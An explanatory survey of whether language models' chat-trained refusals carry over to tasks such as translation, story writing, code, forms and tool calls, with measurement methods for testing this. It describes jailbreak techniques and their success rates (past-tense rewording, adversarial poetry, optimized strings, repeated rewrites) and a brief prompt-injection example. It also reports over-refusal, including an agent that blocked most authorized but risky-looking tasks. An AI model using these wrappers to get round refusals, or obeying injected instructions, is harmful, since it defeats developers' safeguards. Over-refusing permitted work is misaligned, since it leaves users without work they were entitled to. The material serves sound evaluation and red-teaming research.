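# Task wrappers and language model refusals: do refusals learned in chat carry over to other tasks?

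## Refusal training and how refusals are tested

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. Companies turn these models into chat assistants, and most assistants refuse some requests, such as those for help with a break-in or with writing malicious software. Safety training is the part of a model's training that teaches it to refuse. Most published examples for safety training are questions or instructions like those a person types into a chat window. But people also use the same models to translate documents, complete program code, fill in forms and operate other software. A harmful request can arrive inside any of these tasks, and a model that refuses it in chat may not refuse it there. Researchers can measure how often refusals carry over, provided they know what the model learned from and what they are counting.

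### How a model learns to refuse

The first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text from web pages, books and code, does not give it a settled habit of refusing. Researchers can see where the habit comes from in *Olmo 3*, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers released the model at each stage. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that, before any further training, the 7-billion-parameter version gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. The rate fell to 8.9% after a first round of supervised training, which produced a version that reasons before it answers, and to 3.0% after a second round, which turned that version into the chat model.

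In supervised training, developers pair each prompt with the reply they want and train the model to imitate it, making each word of the reply more probable given the prompt and the preceding words. The reply is a helpful answer for ordinary prompts and a refusal for harmful ones. Developers pool both kinds of examples and train the model to minimize the sum of −log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th word of the desired reply, and π is the probability the model gives that word. This objective has no separate term for harm, so how the model responds to a new prompt depends on what it learned from the harmful prompts in the pool.

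A model can learn to refuse from few examples. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety examples usually make up about 5% of the training pairs, which is often enough for the model to reply safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. The figure goes back to *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), in which Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues took 2,000 questions that hired workers had used to provoke a chat model, had GPT-3.5 write safe replies, and mixed varying numbers of these pairs into 20,000 ordinary instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 pairs made a small LLaMA model much less harmful.

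Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the classic version, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer. *RISA* (2026) traces this approach from early work on human preferences through OpenAI's InstructGPT. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. The score can also come from written rules. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. For the supervised stage, a reasoning model is given the relevant policy and answers each safety-related prompt. OpenAI then removes the policy text from the training example, so that the new model has to learn to recall the policy unprompted. For the reinforcement stage,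 a reward model with access to the policy grades the replies.

OpenAI's models up to o3 learned in this way to comply fully or refuse outright. GPT-5 was instead trained with the reward r = h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe reply gets a reward of zero however helpful it is, but a reply that withholds the dangerous detail and offers general guidance can still score well. This is probably better for users, but it makes refusals harder to count, since many replies are now neither a refusal nor what the user asked for.

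Later training stages can weaken what the supervised stage taught. In Olmo 3, preference training raised the rate of unsafe answers, and reinforcement learning then partly reversed the increase. The finished chat model gave unsafe answers 3.9% of the time, slightly more often than after supervised training alone.

### Why the examples come from chat

The published recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025) includes 2,152,112 supervised examples for the chat model, of which 110,295, again about 5%, concern safety. The safety examples come from three collections of prompts written for chat assistants, which the team had already used for an earlier model, *Tulu 3* (2024). The recipe also includes 227,579 examples of tool use, which teach the model to operate outside software. Some of these contain refusals, but the ones *Olmo 3* describes are for cases where the model lacks the information or the tool it needs.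 So as far as the recipe shows, the tool-use examples did not teach the model to decline harmful uses of tools. Commercial developers may well mix their data differently.

*LLM360 K2* (2025), the report on another open model, likewise describes its safety data as chat entries, questions and conversations, nearly all in English. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found a similar pattern, with chat-style questions or instructions in 88 of them, multiple-choice questions in 24 and sentences to complete in 9. English was the only language in 113. The reviewers left out datasets for code-generation models and looked mainly for material that fits a chat format, so their count somewhat overstates how much of the field's data is in chat form.

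There seem to be two causes. Most people use these models through chat, so developers first saw misuse there and collected their first examples of it there. Developers also build new datasets from older ones, which carries forward a format that was natural in 2022. Of the 59 datasets from 2024 that Röttger and colleagues found, 34 drew wholly or partly on older ones.

### How researchers count refusals

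A refusal test needs a set of harmful requests, a model to answer them, and a judge to label the responses. The requests usually come from a public collection such as HarmBench or StrongREJECT. The judge can be a person, a list of telltale phrases or, most often now, another language model with written instructions. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of requests that draw a response the judge labels harmful.

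Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) formalize the second of these in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Take a harmful prompt P and a transformation τ that rewrites it. The model L produces the response L(τ(P)), and the judge J returns 1 if that response counts as a success and 0 if not. The attack success rate is the average of J(L(τ(P)); P) over the test set. When τ changes nothing, the test is the harmful question asked directly. The last P in the formula means that the judge compares the response with the original request, whatever form the model received it in.

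The refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) have their judges label each reply as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. A reply that engages with a hateful question by correcting its false premise counts as safe compliance, so it lowers the refusal rate without changing the attack success rate.

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on both counts and be useless, so testers add harmless requests that sound harmful. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" asks how to stop a computer program. Over-refusal means declining an acceptable request, or, as a judge prompt from *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, one that "sounds harmful but is actually benign". XSTest and OR-Bench consist largely of such requests.

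More refusal training tends to produce more over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, answered 48% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on 256 plain refusals and 16% after 2,048. Its compliance with harmful prompts was near zero throughout, so the extra examples added almost no safety. When the training replies gave the reason for declining but left out the refusal sentence itself, the model still answered about 70% of the safe prompts after training on up to 1,024 examples.

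Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. This is compatible with the finding that training a single model on more refusals makes it refuse more harmless prompts, because the comparison across models also reflects differences between developers. Their training varies in how well it teaches a model to separate harmful prompts from those that only sound alarming, so a high refusal rate on its own is weak evidence that a model can tell them apart.

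### How far to trust the judge

All the results above depend on correctly labeling which responses are refusals. The simplest judge searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but it performs poorly. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, scored several judges on spotting refusals using F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. Keyword matching scored 71.0, GPT-4 scored 98.1, and their own small model, WildGuard, scored 92.8. They also explain why detecting harm alone is not enough. A wrong refusal of the Python question and a correct answer to it are both harmless, so a harm label cannot distinguish them.

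People find refusal easier to recognize than harm. Rao and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score (kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.72 on whether a response was a refusal and 0.50 on whether it was harmful. The gap was wider for the two automatic judges that Al Hasan and Biswas used. Across models, the judges' results correlated almost perfectly for over-refusal (r = 0.990) but weakly for harmful compliance (r = 0.356). For one Llama model, the first judge's harmful rate was 0.11% and the second's was 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly about partial answers, such as indirect help or a warning followed by compliance.

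That makes the refusal rate the steadier measure, but not necessarily the more important one. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers increasingly question equating refusal with safety, and GPT-5's training is a good reason to do so. It is sensible to report both the refusal rate and the rate of unsafe content, as does *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which uses WildGuard to measure refusals and LlamaGuard to measure unsafe content in the same responses.

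Judges also do worse on unfamiliar material. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers rated 6,642 responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. Common judge models had agreed closely with people in earlier checks, but here they did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample was hard because it contained only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many plain refusals that judges get right. The result is therefore good evidence about false alarms, which inflate attack success rates, but weak evidence about a judge's overall accuracy. One remedy in the paper is to multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" labels that people confirm. If a judge flags 40 responses in 100 and people confirm half of those, the corrected rate is 20%.

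### When the test differs from the training

Imagine a new shop assistant who learns to ask young customers for identification when they bring beer to the till. She practises for a week without a mistake. Then the shop starts taking orders through an app, and her job is to pack whatever is on the printed list. A sixteen-year-old orders beer, and she packs it. The rule hasn't changed and she still remembers it, but she has only practised it at the till, and packing an order doesn't look like serving a customer there.

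In statistics, distribution shift means that a model is used on cases from a different population than the cases it learned from, while the right response stays the same. It affected the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* when they were given outputs unlike those their makers had checked them on, and it can also affect refusals. A shift axis is one way test prompts can differ from safety-training prompts while the underlying request stays the same. Three such axes come up often.

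Most refusal examples are in English, so developers who adapt a model to another language may have to supply refusals in that language as well. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes a dataset in which about 5% of the samples are unsafe. The developers translated those samples with a conventional translation service because chat models often declined to translate them.

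Wording also affects whether a model refuses. Yuan and colleagues show o3 giving full technical detail for a request phrased as a neutral engineering problem but refusing a blunter request for the same information. Older models were even more sensitive to wording. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a model whose safety training used only plainly worded examples gave harmful answers to more than half of the disguised requests.

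The third axis is the task, meaning what the user asks the model to do with the request. Bianchi and colleagues found an early hint that the task matters. Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I…?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to…") more often than models trained to refuse such instructions did. This change of task is so small that it could as easily be called a change of wording. Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024) tested larger changes in *SG-Bench*. They put 1,442 malicious queries to 13 models as open questions, as a choice between a harmful and a harmless answer, and as a request to judge whether a given answer was safe. Most of the models did worse at choosing and judging answers than at responding to open questions. Mou and colleagues point out that developers designed safety training for open-ended writing. But picking the worse of two answers differs from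 writing it, so part of the gap may reflect a change in what the user was asking for.

Changing one feature of a request often changes another. A request to translate a passage, for example, changes the task and usually adds a second language. If the model then refuses less often, the drop alone does not show whether the task or the language caused it.

### A recipe that must stay secret

The role of the task is easier to see with a harmless example. Suppose a bakery runs an assistant built on a language model and tells it never to reveal the recipe for its moonberry tart, a fictional cake. To enforce this, the developer trains the model on several hundred chat questions about the recipe, each paired with a polite refusal.

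A customer asks in the chat how to make the tart, and the model declines. The model learned the rule from bare requests like this one.

A second customer has got hold of the bakery's recipe card, but it is in Portuguese, which she cannot read. She pastes in the text and asks the model to translate it into English. Although she has not asked the model to reveal anything, a faithful translation would give her a recipe she can follow. Translation here is a task wrapper, a task that carries the request without changing what the customer wants.

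The third customer knows that the assistant can send email and asks it to send the tart recipe to a friend. If the model complies, it puts the recipe in the body of the email as part of a tool call, a structured output that makes outside software act. The chat window may show just a confirmation that the email was sent, in which case a judge who reads only the chat won't see the recipe.

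## What a task wrapper is

Two of the bakery's customers avoided asking the plain question that the assistant had learned to refuse. One gave the assistant a text to translate, and the other had the answer sent somewhere other than the chat window.

### Instruction, payload and output channel

A prompt has up to three parts. The instruction states what the model should do. The payload is the request or text that the instruction applies to. The output channel is the format and destination of the response, such as a chat reply, program code, form fields or a tool call. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, divides prompts into a directive, additional information, output formatting, style instructions and a role. The first three roughly match the instruction, payload and output channel. Style and role can change while the task stays the same, so the definition leaves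 them out.

In a bare request, the instruction is the harmful request itself, there is no payload, and the channel is a chat reply. A task wrapper changes the instruction, the channel or both, while what the requester would obtain stays the same. In symbols, let G(I, P, C) stand for what the requester gains if the model fully carries out instruction I on payload P through channel C. A prompt (I, P, C) wraps a bare request R if I ≠ R or C ≠ chat, and

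G(I, P, C) = G(R, none, chat).

Rewording an instruction does not change the task. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) list several ways of asking a chatbot for the same thing, including "Translate the song", "Can you translate this song?" and pasting in the lyrics with no instruction. They compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found that users increasingly leave the action they want unstated. A tester may therefore have to work out what the task was before deciding whether it changed.

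Some researchers already vary the task while keeping the text fixed. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) showed a model the same eight harmful answers, word for word, either as an assistant's earlier replies in a conversation or as documents from a third party. That change alone shifted the main result by 30 to 32 percentage points. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) placed text in twelve "task frames", such as translating it, continuing it or listing its keywords, and found that Llama-3.1-8B refused the same text in some frames but not in others.

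The channel is harder to vary on its own. Chen, Wu and colleagues (*When Choices Become Risks*, 2026) turned harmful questions into multiple-choice questions in which every option was harmful. They acknowledge that their formats also differ in how strongly they push the model to answer. Most changes of channel have this problem because the user has to add an instruction telling the model about the new format.

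### Three conditions

To count as a wrapper in a test, a prompt should contain the same underlying request as its bare version, use a task people ordinarily give to models, and be produced without searching for wording that gets past the model's refusals.

If the wrapped task doesn't make the same request as the chat, a lower refusal rate may be correct. For example, the assistant should answer a customer who asks when the bakery first sold its moonberry tart, and that answer doesn't show whether the refusal carries over.

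The condition about ordinary use excludes puzzles invented to confuse a model. A developer could make a model refuse all such puzzles with little inconvenience to anyone, but could not do the same with translation. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), translation accounts for 9.06% of conversations, writing fiction for 8.48%, editing or critiquing supplied text for 8.07% and programming for 6.07%. Structured output is also common, at least in software, where it makes up 12.9% of the prompting techniques that *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) counts in prompts taken from program code. By contrast, one of Maskey and colleagues' frames is a request for the words of a sentence in random order, which is useful for studying how a model represents tasks but which few users would ever make.

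Searching for a wording that works inflates the measured rate of harmful answers. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests and to 57% after a single rewrite. When the researchers tried up to 20 rewrites of each request and counted the request as a success if any of them worked, the figure was 88%.

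If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If a rewording works 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 64%, so a model that nearly always refuses could look as if it usually complies. Testers can still use several phrasings of a wrapper if they choose them in advance, average the results instead of keeping the best, and try the bare request equally often.

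### The past tense

Changing "How do I make moonberry tart?" to "How did people make moonberry tart?" is not a task wrapper, because it changes only the wording and the model still has to answer a question in chat. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested models that are now outdated. Their study matters here because it clearly shows a refusal failing to carry over, and because they looked into why.

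Rewording requests in the future tense worked less well than using the past tense. With 20 tries per request, the future tense drew harmful answers from GPT-4o for 61% of requests. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure was 5%, compared with 53% for the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may have contained more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models treat questions about history as more innocent.

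They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests. The attack had succeeded on 74% of requests before this training. The rate fell to 24% when refusals made up 2% of the training mix, and to zero when they made up 5%. Refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 6% and then to 22%. So the model could learn to refuse past-tense requests quite easily, and the most likely reason it hadn't is that its earlier training contained too few of them.

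Oddly, refusals learned in English carry over fairly well to other languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion guess that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages, but represents the past and the present differently. *ASGuard* (2025) offers some support for this. It identifies components of Llama-3.1 that respond to tense and suggests that they mark a past-tense question as a historical inquiry. On this account, the model still detects the harm but does not refuse.

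Some models released after 2024 were still vulnerable to requests rephrased in the past tense. In a joint exercise with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted most attacks but were most vulnerable to this one. OpenAI's o3 resisted it better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied more often. Changing a request's style, translating it or putting it in JSON, a common data format, mostly no longer worked on its own, so resistance to one kind of change evidently does not guarantee resistance to another.

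### Other changes that leave the task alone

Translating a question into Swahili doesn't change the task, but the model may not understand the translation. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes an audit of non-harmful answers from four small models. In Igbo and Swahili, only 17.9% of these answers were real refusals, while 79.2% were unusable or declined the request because of its language. A tester who counted every harmless answer as a refusal would mistake poor comprehension for caution. OpenAI saw something similar in the Claude models, which resisted requests in Guaraní apparently because they could not understand them.

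A persona tells the model who to be. Personas are very common, and role assignment accounts for over 45% of the techniques in *Prompts in the Wild*. But a model told to play a pastry chef and explain a tart still has to answer the same question about the tart. A cipher disguises the letters of a request and has few ordinary uses.

Optimized strings are sequences of characters, often gibberish, that a computer finds by searching for text that makes a model comply. They fail the conditions on ordinary use and on search, and they may work only on particular models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried strings that other researchers had optimized against Vicuna, an early open model. The strings succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but on only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Past-tense questions succeeded on 65% of requests to GPT-4o, according to the same judge.

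With a task wrapper, the person giving the task wants the harmful result, unlike when a third party hides instructions in a document. Suppose a baker asks the assistant to summarize a supplier's brochure, and the supplier has hidden an instruction in it to email them the tart recipe. The baker wants only a summary, so if the assistant sends the recipe, it obeys the supplier instead of the baker.

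### Hard cases

Poems are a borderline case because a user can put a request into verse or ask for an answer in verse. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) covers requests in verse. One fixed instruction turned 1,200 harmful prompts into poems, and the share of harmful answers across 25 models rose from 8% to 43%. It rose from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's models and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's. The paper's harmless sample describes a baker's oven and ends by asking how to make a layered cake. The model's task is still to explain a method, so this is a change of style. Asking the model to write a poem that contains the method would be a wrapper.

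Bisconti and colleagues also wrote 20 poems by hand, which drew harmful answers 62% of the time. The underlying requests differed from those in the converted poems, so the higher figure does not show that handmade poems work better. The fixed conversion is the better measurement, although it used five of the handmade poems as models of style. Bisconti and colleagues accept that turning a request into verse slightly changes its meaning. They checked that each converted poem stayed in the same category of harm, but a poem could pass that check and still contain a different request.

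A role-play prompt may or may not be a task wrapper. If the model is asked to pretend to be a pirate and then answer the question, the user has added a persona, but the task is still to answer the question. If it is asked to write a scene in which a pirate teaches an apprentice, the task is now to write fiction, so the prompt is a story wrapper. Some role-play prompts also tell the model that the character is free to ignore rules. A test of how the task affects refusals should leave that out, because it is an added argument for complying.

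A request to classify harmful text, such as by saying whether a message is offensive, is usually not a wrapper, because the user gets only a label, which is no use for harming anyone. Models sometimes refuse anyway. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested models under various personas and found that they wrongly refused to judge offensiveness 14.68% of the time, compared with 1.37% for judging how two sentences relate logically. Classification therefore makes a good control. If a model refuses both to label a text and to translate it, the alarming words in the text may be causing both refusals.

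Maskey and colleagues count any refusal of a benign task as over-refusal, however harmful the text. By that standard, Llama-3.1-8B's over-refusal rate was 36.7% for translation, 27.7% for labelling sentiment and 1.6% for marking parts of speech, though the figures for translation and sentiment rest on fewer than 50 prompts each. It seems wrong to treat translation and labelling alike, because a translation, unlike a sentiment label, can give readers instructions they could not read before.

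A request that appears nowhere in the prompt is harder still. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, split harmful requests into fragments and asked models to synthesize the information. They required that no single fragment state the request and that the fragments together imply it, which is a good way to show that the request is still the same. In short prompts, 15 models responded safely to 52–60% of such requests on average, depending on how the fragments fitted together.

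By the definition, this is a wrapper, since synthesizing documents is an ordinary task and the requester would get the same thing. But Fu and colleagues also tested a version in which the text contained the full request and the user asked the same neutral question, and the models responded safely every time. So the failures in this experiment came from having to infer the goal, not from the change of task alone.

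### When the wrapped request is a different request

The condition that the request stay the same causes the most trouble, because changing the task often changes what the requester gets. Even a change of tense can do this. In an example from OpenAI, testers put a question about promoting racism into the past tense, which turned it into a history question. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 replied with an account of segregation laws, propaganda and false racial science that could appear in a history book. The same rewriting left another request more or less intact. When the testers asked how restaurant owners used to deceive health inspectors, o4-mini gave detailed methods that an owner could use today.

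*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) groups nine tasks by how much the output depends on the user's text. Translating, polishing and summarizing depend on it heavily. Extending a text, explaining it or making a story from it also draws on what the model knows, and writing new posts on the same topic relies mostly on that knowledge. The task therefore affects what the requester gains. A person who supplies a text and asks for a translation already has the information in some form. A summary gives them less than the source, and how much less depends on its length. An extension may give them information that is new to them.

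A story may describe a harmful act without the details needed to carry it out. Judges can miss this if they only check whether the model complied. Chen and colleagues address a similar problem with two measures. The broader one counts a response that favours or justifies a harmful option, and the stricter one also requires concrete steps or other information that makes the harm substantially easier. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed in 2024 that OpenAI's o1 models often complied in a less useful way, such as by explaining how to write an article instead of writing it.

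Tool calls may give the requester more than a bare request would, because the model can act as well as provide information. For example, a model with access to a company's records can delete them, instead of only explaining how to. Whether the deletion is harmful may depend on facts outside the wording of the request, such as who owns the records and who approved the deletion. A refusal is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the action was authorized. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of the same workflow that differ in whether the action is authorized and in whether it looks risky. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorized actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorized tasks that looked risky.

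To check whether a wrapped prompt and a bare request are comparable, a tester can ask whether a fully compliant response to the wrapped prompt would also satisfy the bare request. If the response would satisfy only part of the bare request, the tester can narrow that request to match. For example, if the wrapped prompt asks for a one-paragraph summary, the fair comparison is a bare request for a one-paragraph outline.

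### One recipe in five wrappers

The bakery could run this check by giving each output to a baker who has never seen the moonberry tart. The table compares five wrapped prompts with the bare question "How do I make moonberry tart?"

| Wrapper | Instruction and payload | Output channel | What changes | What the customer obtains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Translate the Portuguese recipe card into English | Chat reply | Instruction | The full recipe, if the card is complete |
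| Story | Continue a scene in which a baker teaches the tart to an apprentice | Chat reply | Instruction | The recipe, if the scene includes amounts and times |
| Code | Complete a program that prints the steps for the tart | Program code | Instruction and channel | The full recipe, if the steps are real |
| Form | Fill in a form that lists each ingredient and its weight | Form fields | Instruction and channel | The ingredients without the method |
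| Tool call | Send the recipe to a friend | Email | Instruction and channel | Delivery of the full recipe to the friend |

Only the translation prompt contains the recipe. The other four contain only a request for it, so the model has to supply it from what it knows. A model that had never learned the recipe could still translate the card, but it would have to invent the steps in the program. A judge who did not know the real recipe would then mistake the code for a leak.

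The form fails the check as it stands, because a list of weights isn't enough to bake a tart. It should be compared with a narrower bare question, "What goes into moonberry tart, and how much of each?" The email passes the check for the recipe itself, but it also sends the recipe to someone else. A closer comparison would have the assistant write the recipe in chat for the customer to forward.

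## How to measure whether a refusal carries over

A matched pair consists of a bare request and the same request wrapped in another task. A tester runs many such pairs through the model and compares the results. If the model refuses every bare request, its refusals carry over completely when it also refuses every wrapped one, and not at all when it refuses none. Anything in between is partial transfer, which testers can quantify in two main ways.

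### Raw drop and conditioned divergence

The raw drop is the refusal rate on bare requests minus the refusal rate on wrapped ones. For n matched pairs, let Bᵢ be 1 if the model refuses request i when it is bare and 0 if not, and let Wᵢ be the same for the wrapped version. Then

raw drop = (ΣBᵢ − ΣWᵢ) / n.

Conditioned divergence ignores the requests that the model answered when they were bare. It is the share of the remaining requests that lead to unsafe behaviour when wrapped. If Uᵢ is 1 when the wrapped version leads to unsafe behaviour and 0 when it doesn't, then

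conditioned divergence = ΣBᵢUᵢ / ΣBᵢ.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) introduced this measure in *Behavior Beyond Text* to compare refusals in chat with tool calls. They found values between 10% and 52% for five open models under ordinary prompting.

Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 bare requests and answers the other 20. When the tester wraps all 100, the model answers 24 of the 80 harmfully and still refuses the other 56. It also refuses 6 of the 20 it had answered before.

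| | Refuses when wrapped | Answers harmfully when wrapped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses when bare | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Answers when bare | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The refusal rate falls from 80% to 62%, a raw drop of 18 points. The conditioned divergence is 24/80, or 30%. The raw drop is smaller because the 6 new refusals offset 6 of the 24 that disappeared, and because it is a share of all 100 requests instead of the 80 originally refused.

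When every response is either a refusal or a harmful answer, the two measures are related by

raw drop = r × c − (1 − r) × g,

where r is the refusal rate on bare requests, c is the conditioned divergence, and g is the share of requests answered bare that the model refuses when wrapped. Here that is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.18. If the model had refused only half of the bare requests, the same values of c and g would have given a raw drop of zero. A tester who reported only the raw drop would then conclude that the wrapper had no effect, although it changed the outcome for 30 requests in 100.

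Gupta and colleagues chose the conditioned measure so that a model's refusal rate in chat would not affect the result. This removes the rate from the formula, but models still differ in which requests they refuse. A model that refuses only the most blatant requests is tested only on those, and it may refuse them more firmly in any form. A fairer comparison between models would use only requests that all of them refuse when bare.

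### The noise floor

Conditioning is also flawed because it selects requests by the result of a single run, which is partly luck. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal in one run and an answer in the next.

Suppose the model always refuses 70 of the 100 bare requests, never refuses 10, and refuses the other 20 half the time. In a typical run it refuses 80, including 10 of the uncertain 20. If the tester asks all 100 again without a wrapper, the model will answer about 5 of those 10. The conditioned divergence is then 5/80, or about 6%, even though the prompts are the same. The raw drop stays near zero, because the model will also refuse about 5 of the uncertain requests that it answered the first time.

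More generally, if pᵢ is the probability that the model refuses bare request i, the expected conditioned divergence with no wrapper is roughly

noise floor = Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σpᵢ.

A model that refuses a request in one run may answer it in another, even without a task wrapper. To account for this, the tester uses one bare run, without the wrapper, to select requests the model refuses, then compares a fresh bare run with a wrapped run on those requests. If the model answers 6% of them harmfully in the fresh bare run and 30% in the wrapped run, the wrapper accounts for about 24 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues define their measure with a single chat run per request, so noise may explain some of the divergence they found, especially where it was small.

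The size of the noise floor depends on the model and its settings. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word. Even at zero, 5–12% of prompts received more than one label (refusal, partial or compliance) over the five runs. At a temperature of 1, 13–24% did. These figures overstate the noise floor because they count any change across five runs and use three labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.

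Some of this instability comes from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but the judge labelled them inconsistently for 9 of the prompts. Instability also varies with the type of request. Llama 3.1 8B was by far the least stable on requests for copyrighted text and the most stable on requests about self-harm, so a test set with many copyright requests will have a high floor.

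Other models have shown almost no noise at temperature zero. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, ran 370 harmful prompts five times each on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's wording differed in 98% of the repeats, but the judge's verdict on whether a response was unsafe never changed for either model. Testers therefore have to measure the noise floor for each model, temperature and set of labels, and can't use one from another study.

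A tester can also check for noise with McNemar's test, which compares how many requests changed in each direction between the two versions. If only noise is at work, a change is equally likely in either direction. In the example, 24 requests went from refusal to harmful answer and 6 went the other way. A fair coin tossed 30 times would give a split at least that uneven about once in 700 tries, so noise is a poor explanation. The test works poorly when few requests change. Zhou and colleagues typically had about 26 changed requests per comparison, and they estimate that they could reliably detect only splits of about 78% to 22% or more uneven. The test also misses a wrapper that changes equally many requests in each direction.

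### Several templates for each wrapper

A template is the fixed text that a tester puts around each request, such as "Translate the following into English". A result from one template may not hold for another, and running the same prompt again does not show how much its wording matters.

Zhou and colleagues posed each request in its original wording and in four others: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. The rate of unsafe answers, averaged over five models, was between 8% and 13% for every version. But 5–13% of the requests that a model handled safely in the original wording drew an unsafe answer in at least one of the others. On average, testing a single wording found only about 53% of the requests that drew an unsafe answer in at least one of the five.

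Counting a prompt as a failure if the model fails on any wording of it would normally inflate the result, because more tries give more chances to fail. But for the two models that Zhou and colleagues reran, five tries with the original wording produced no new failures, so the extra failures came from the rewording. When they reworded 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, models also newly refused 6–18% of them.

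Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, found a similar pattern in ordinary tool use that did not involve refusals. They gave three models 150 tasks that required a correct tool call. At most 2.7% of the tasks changed between success and failure over ten runs at temperature zero. They then made trivial changes to the prompts, such as removing extra spaces or putting a label around the request. Each model's average score moved by about two points or less, but the set of tasks it got right changed a great deal. By their measure, the variation between wordings was 11 to 58 times as large as the variation between runs.

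Rewording a request can change whether a model refuses it, even if the task stays the same. This particularly affects conditioned divergence, which counts every refusal that disappears and ignores those that appear. If a tester compares one bare wording with one wrapped wording, some of the divergence may therefore come from the rewording alone. Averaging over several wordings of both the wrapper and the bare request addresses this. The divergence among the bare rewordings also gives a second, usually higher floor, which a wrapper's divergence has to exceed before it can be attributed to the task.

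### Harmless requests in the same wrapper

A model may refuse a wrapped request because of the wrapper rather than what is being requested. To check for this, the tester puts harmless requests in the same wrapper and subtracts their refusal rate from the rate for harmful requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the difference the harm gap in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*.

One study tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on requests in which look-alike characters replaced ordinary letters. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones on similar topics, a gap of 82 points. With the look-alike characters, it refused 99% of both. A test with only harmful requests would have rated Llama slightly safer with the look-alike characters than in plain text, even though it refused harmless requests just as often. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of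 the harmful requests in look-alike characters and 30% of the harmless ones, a gap of 61 points. Harmless requests can serve as the same control for translation or form-filling.

Zhang and colleagues also separated the effect of the characters from the effect of the instructions around them. Tests of encodings usually include a template with a note that the text is encoded and an instruction to work with it. When Zhang and colleagues put unaltered requests in that template, they found that the template caused the loss of the harm gap for two of the four models, while the characters caused it for a third. A tester of task wrappers can do something similar by keeping the text of a form, for example, in the prompt but asking for an ordinary chat answer. If refusals still fall, filling in the form did not cause the drop.

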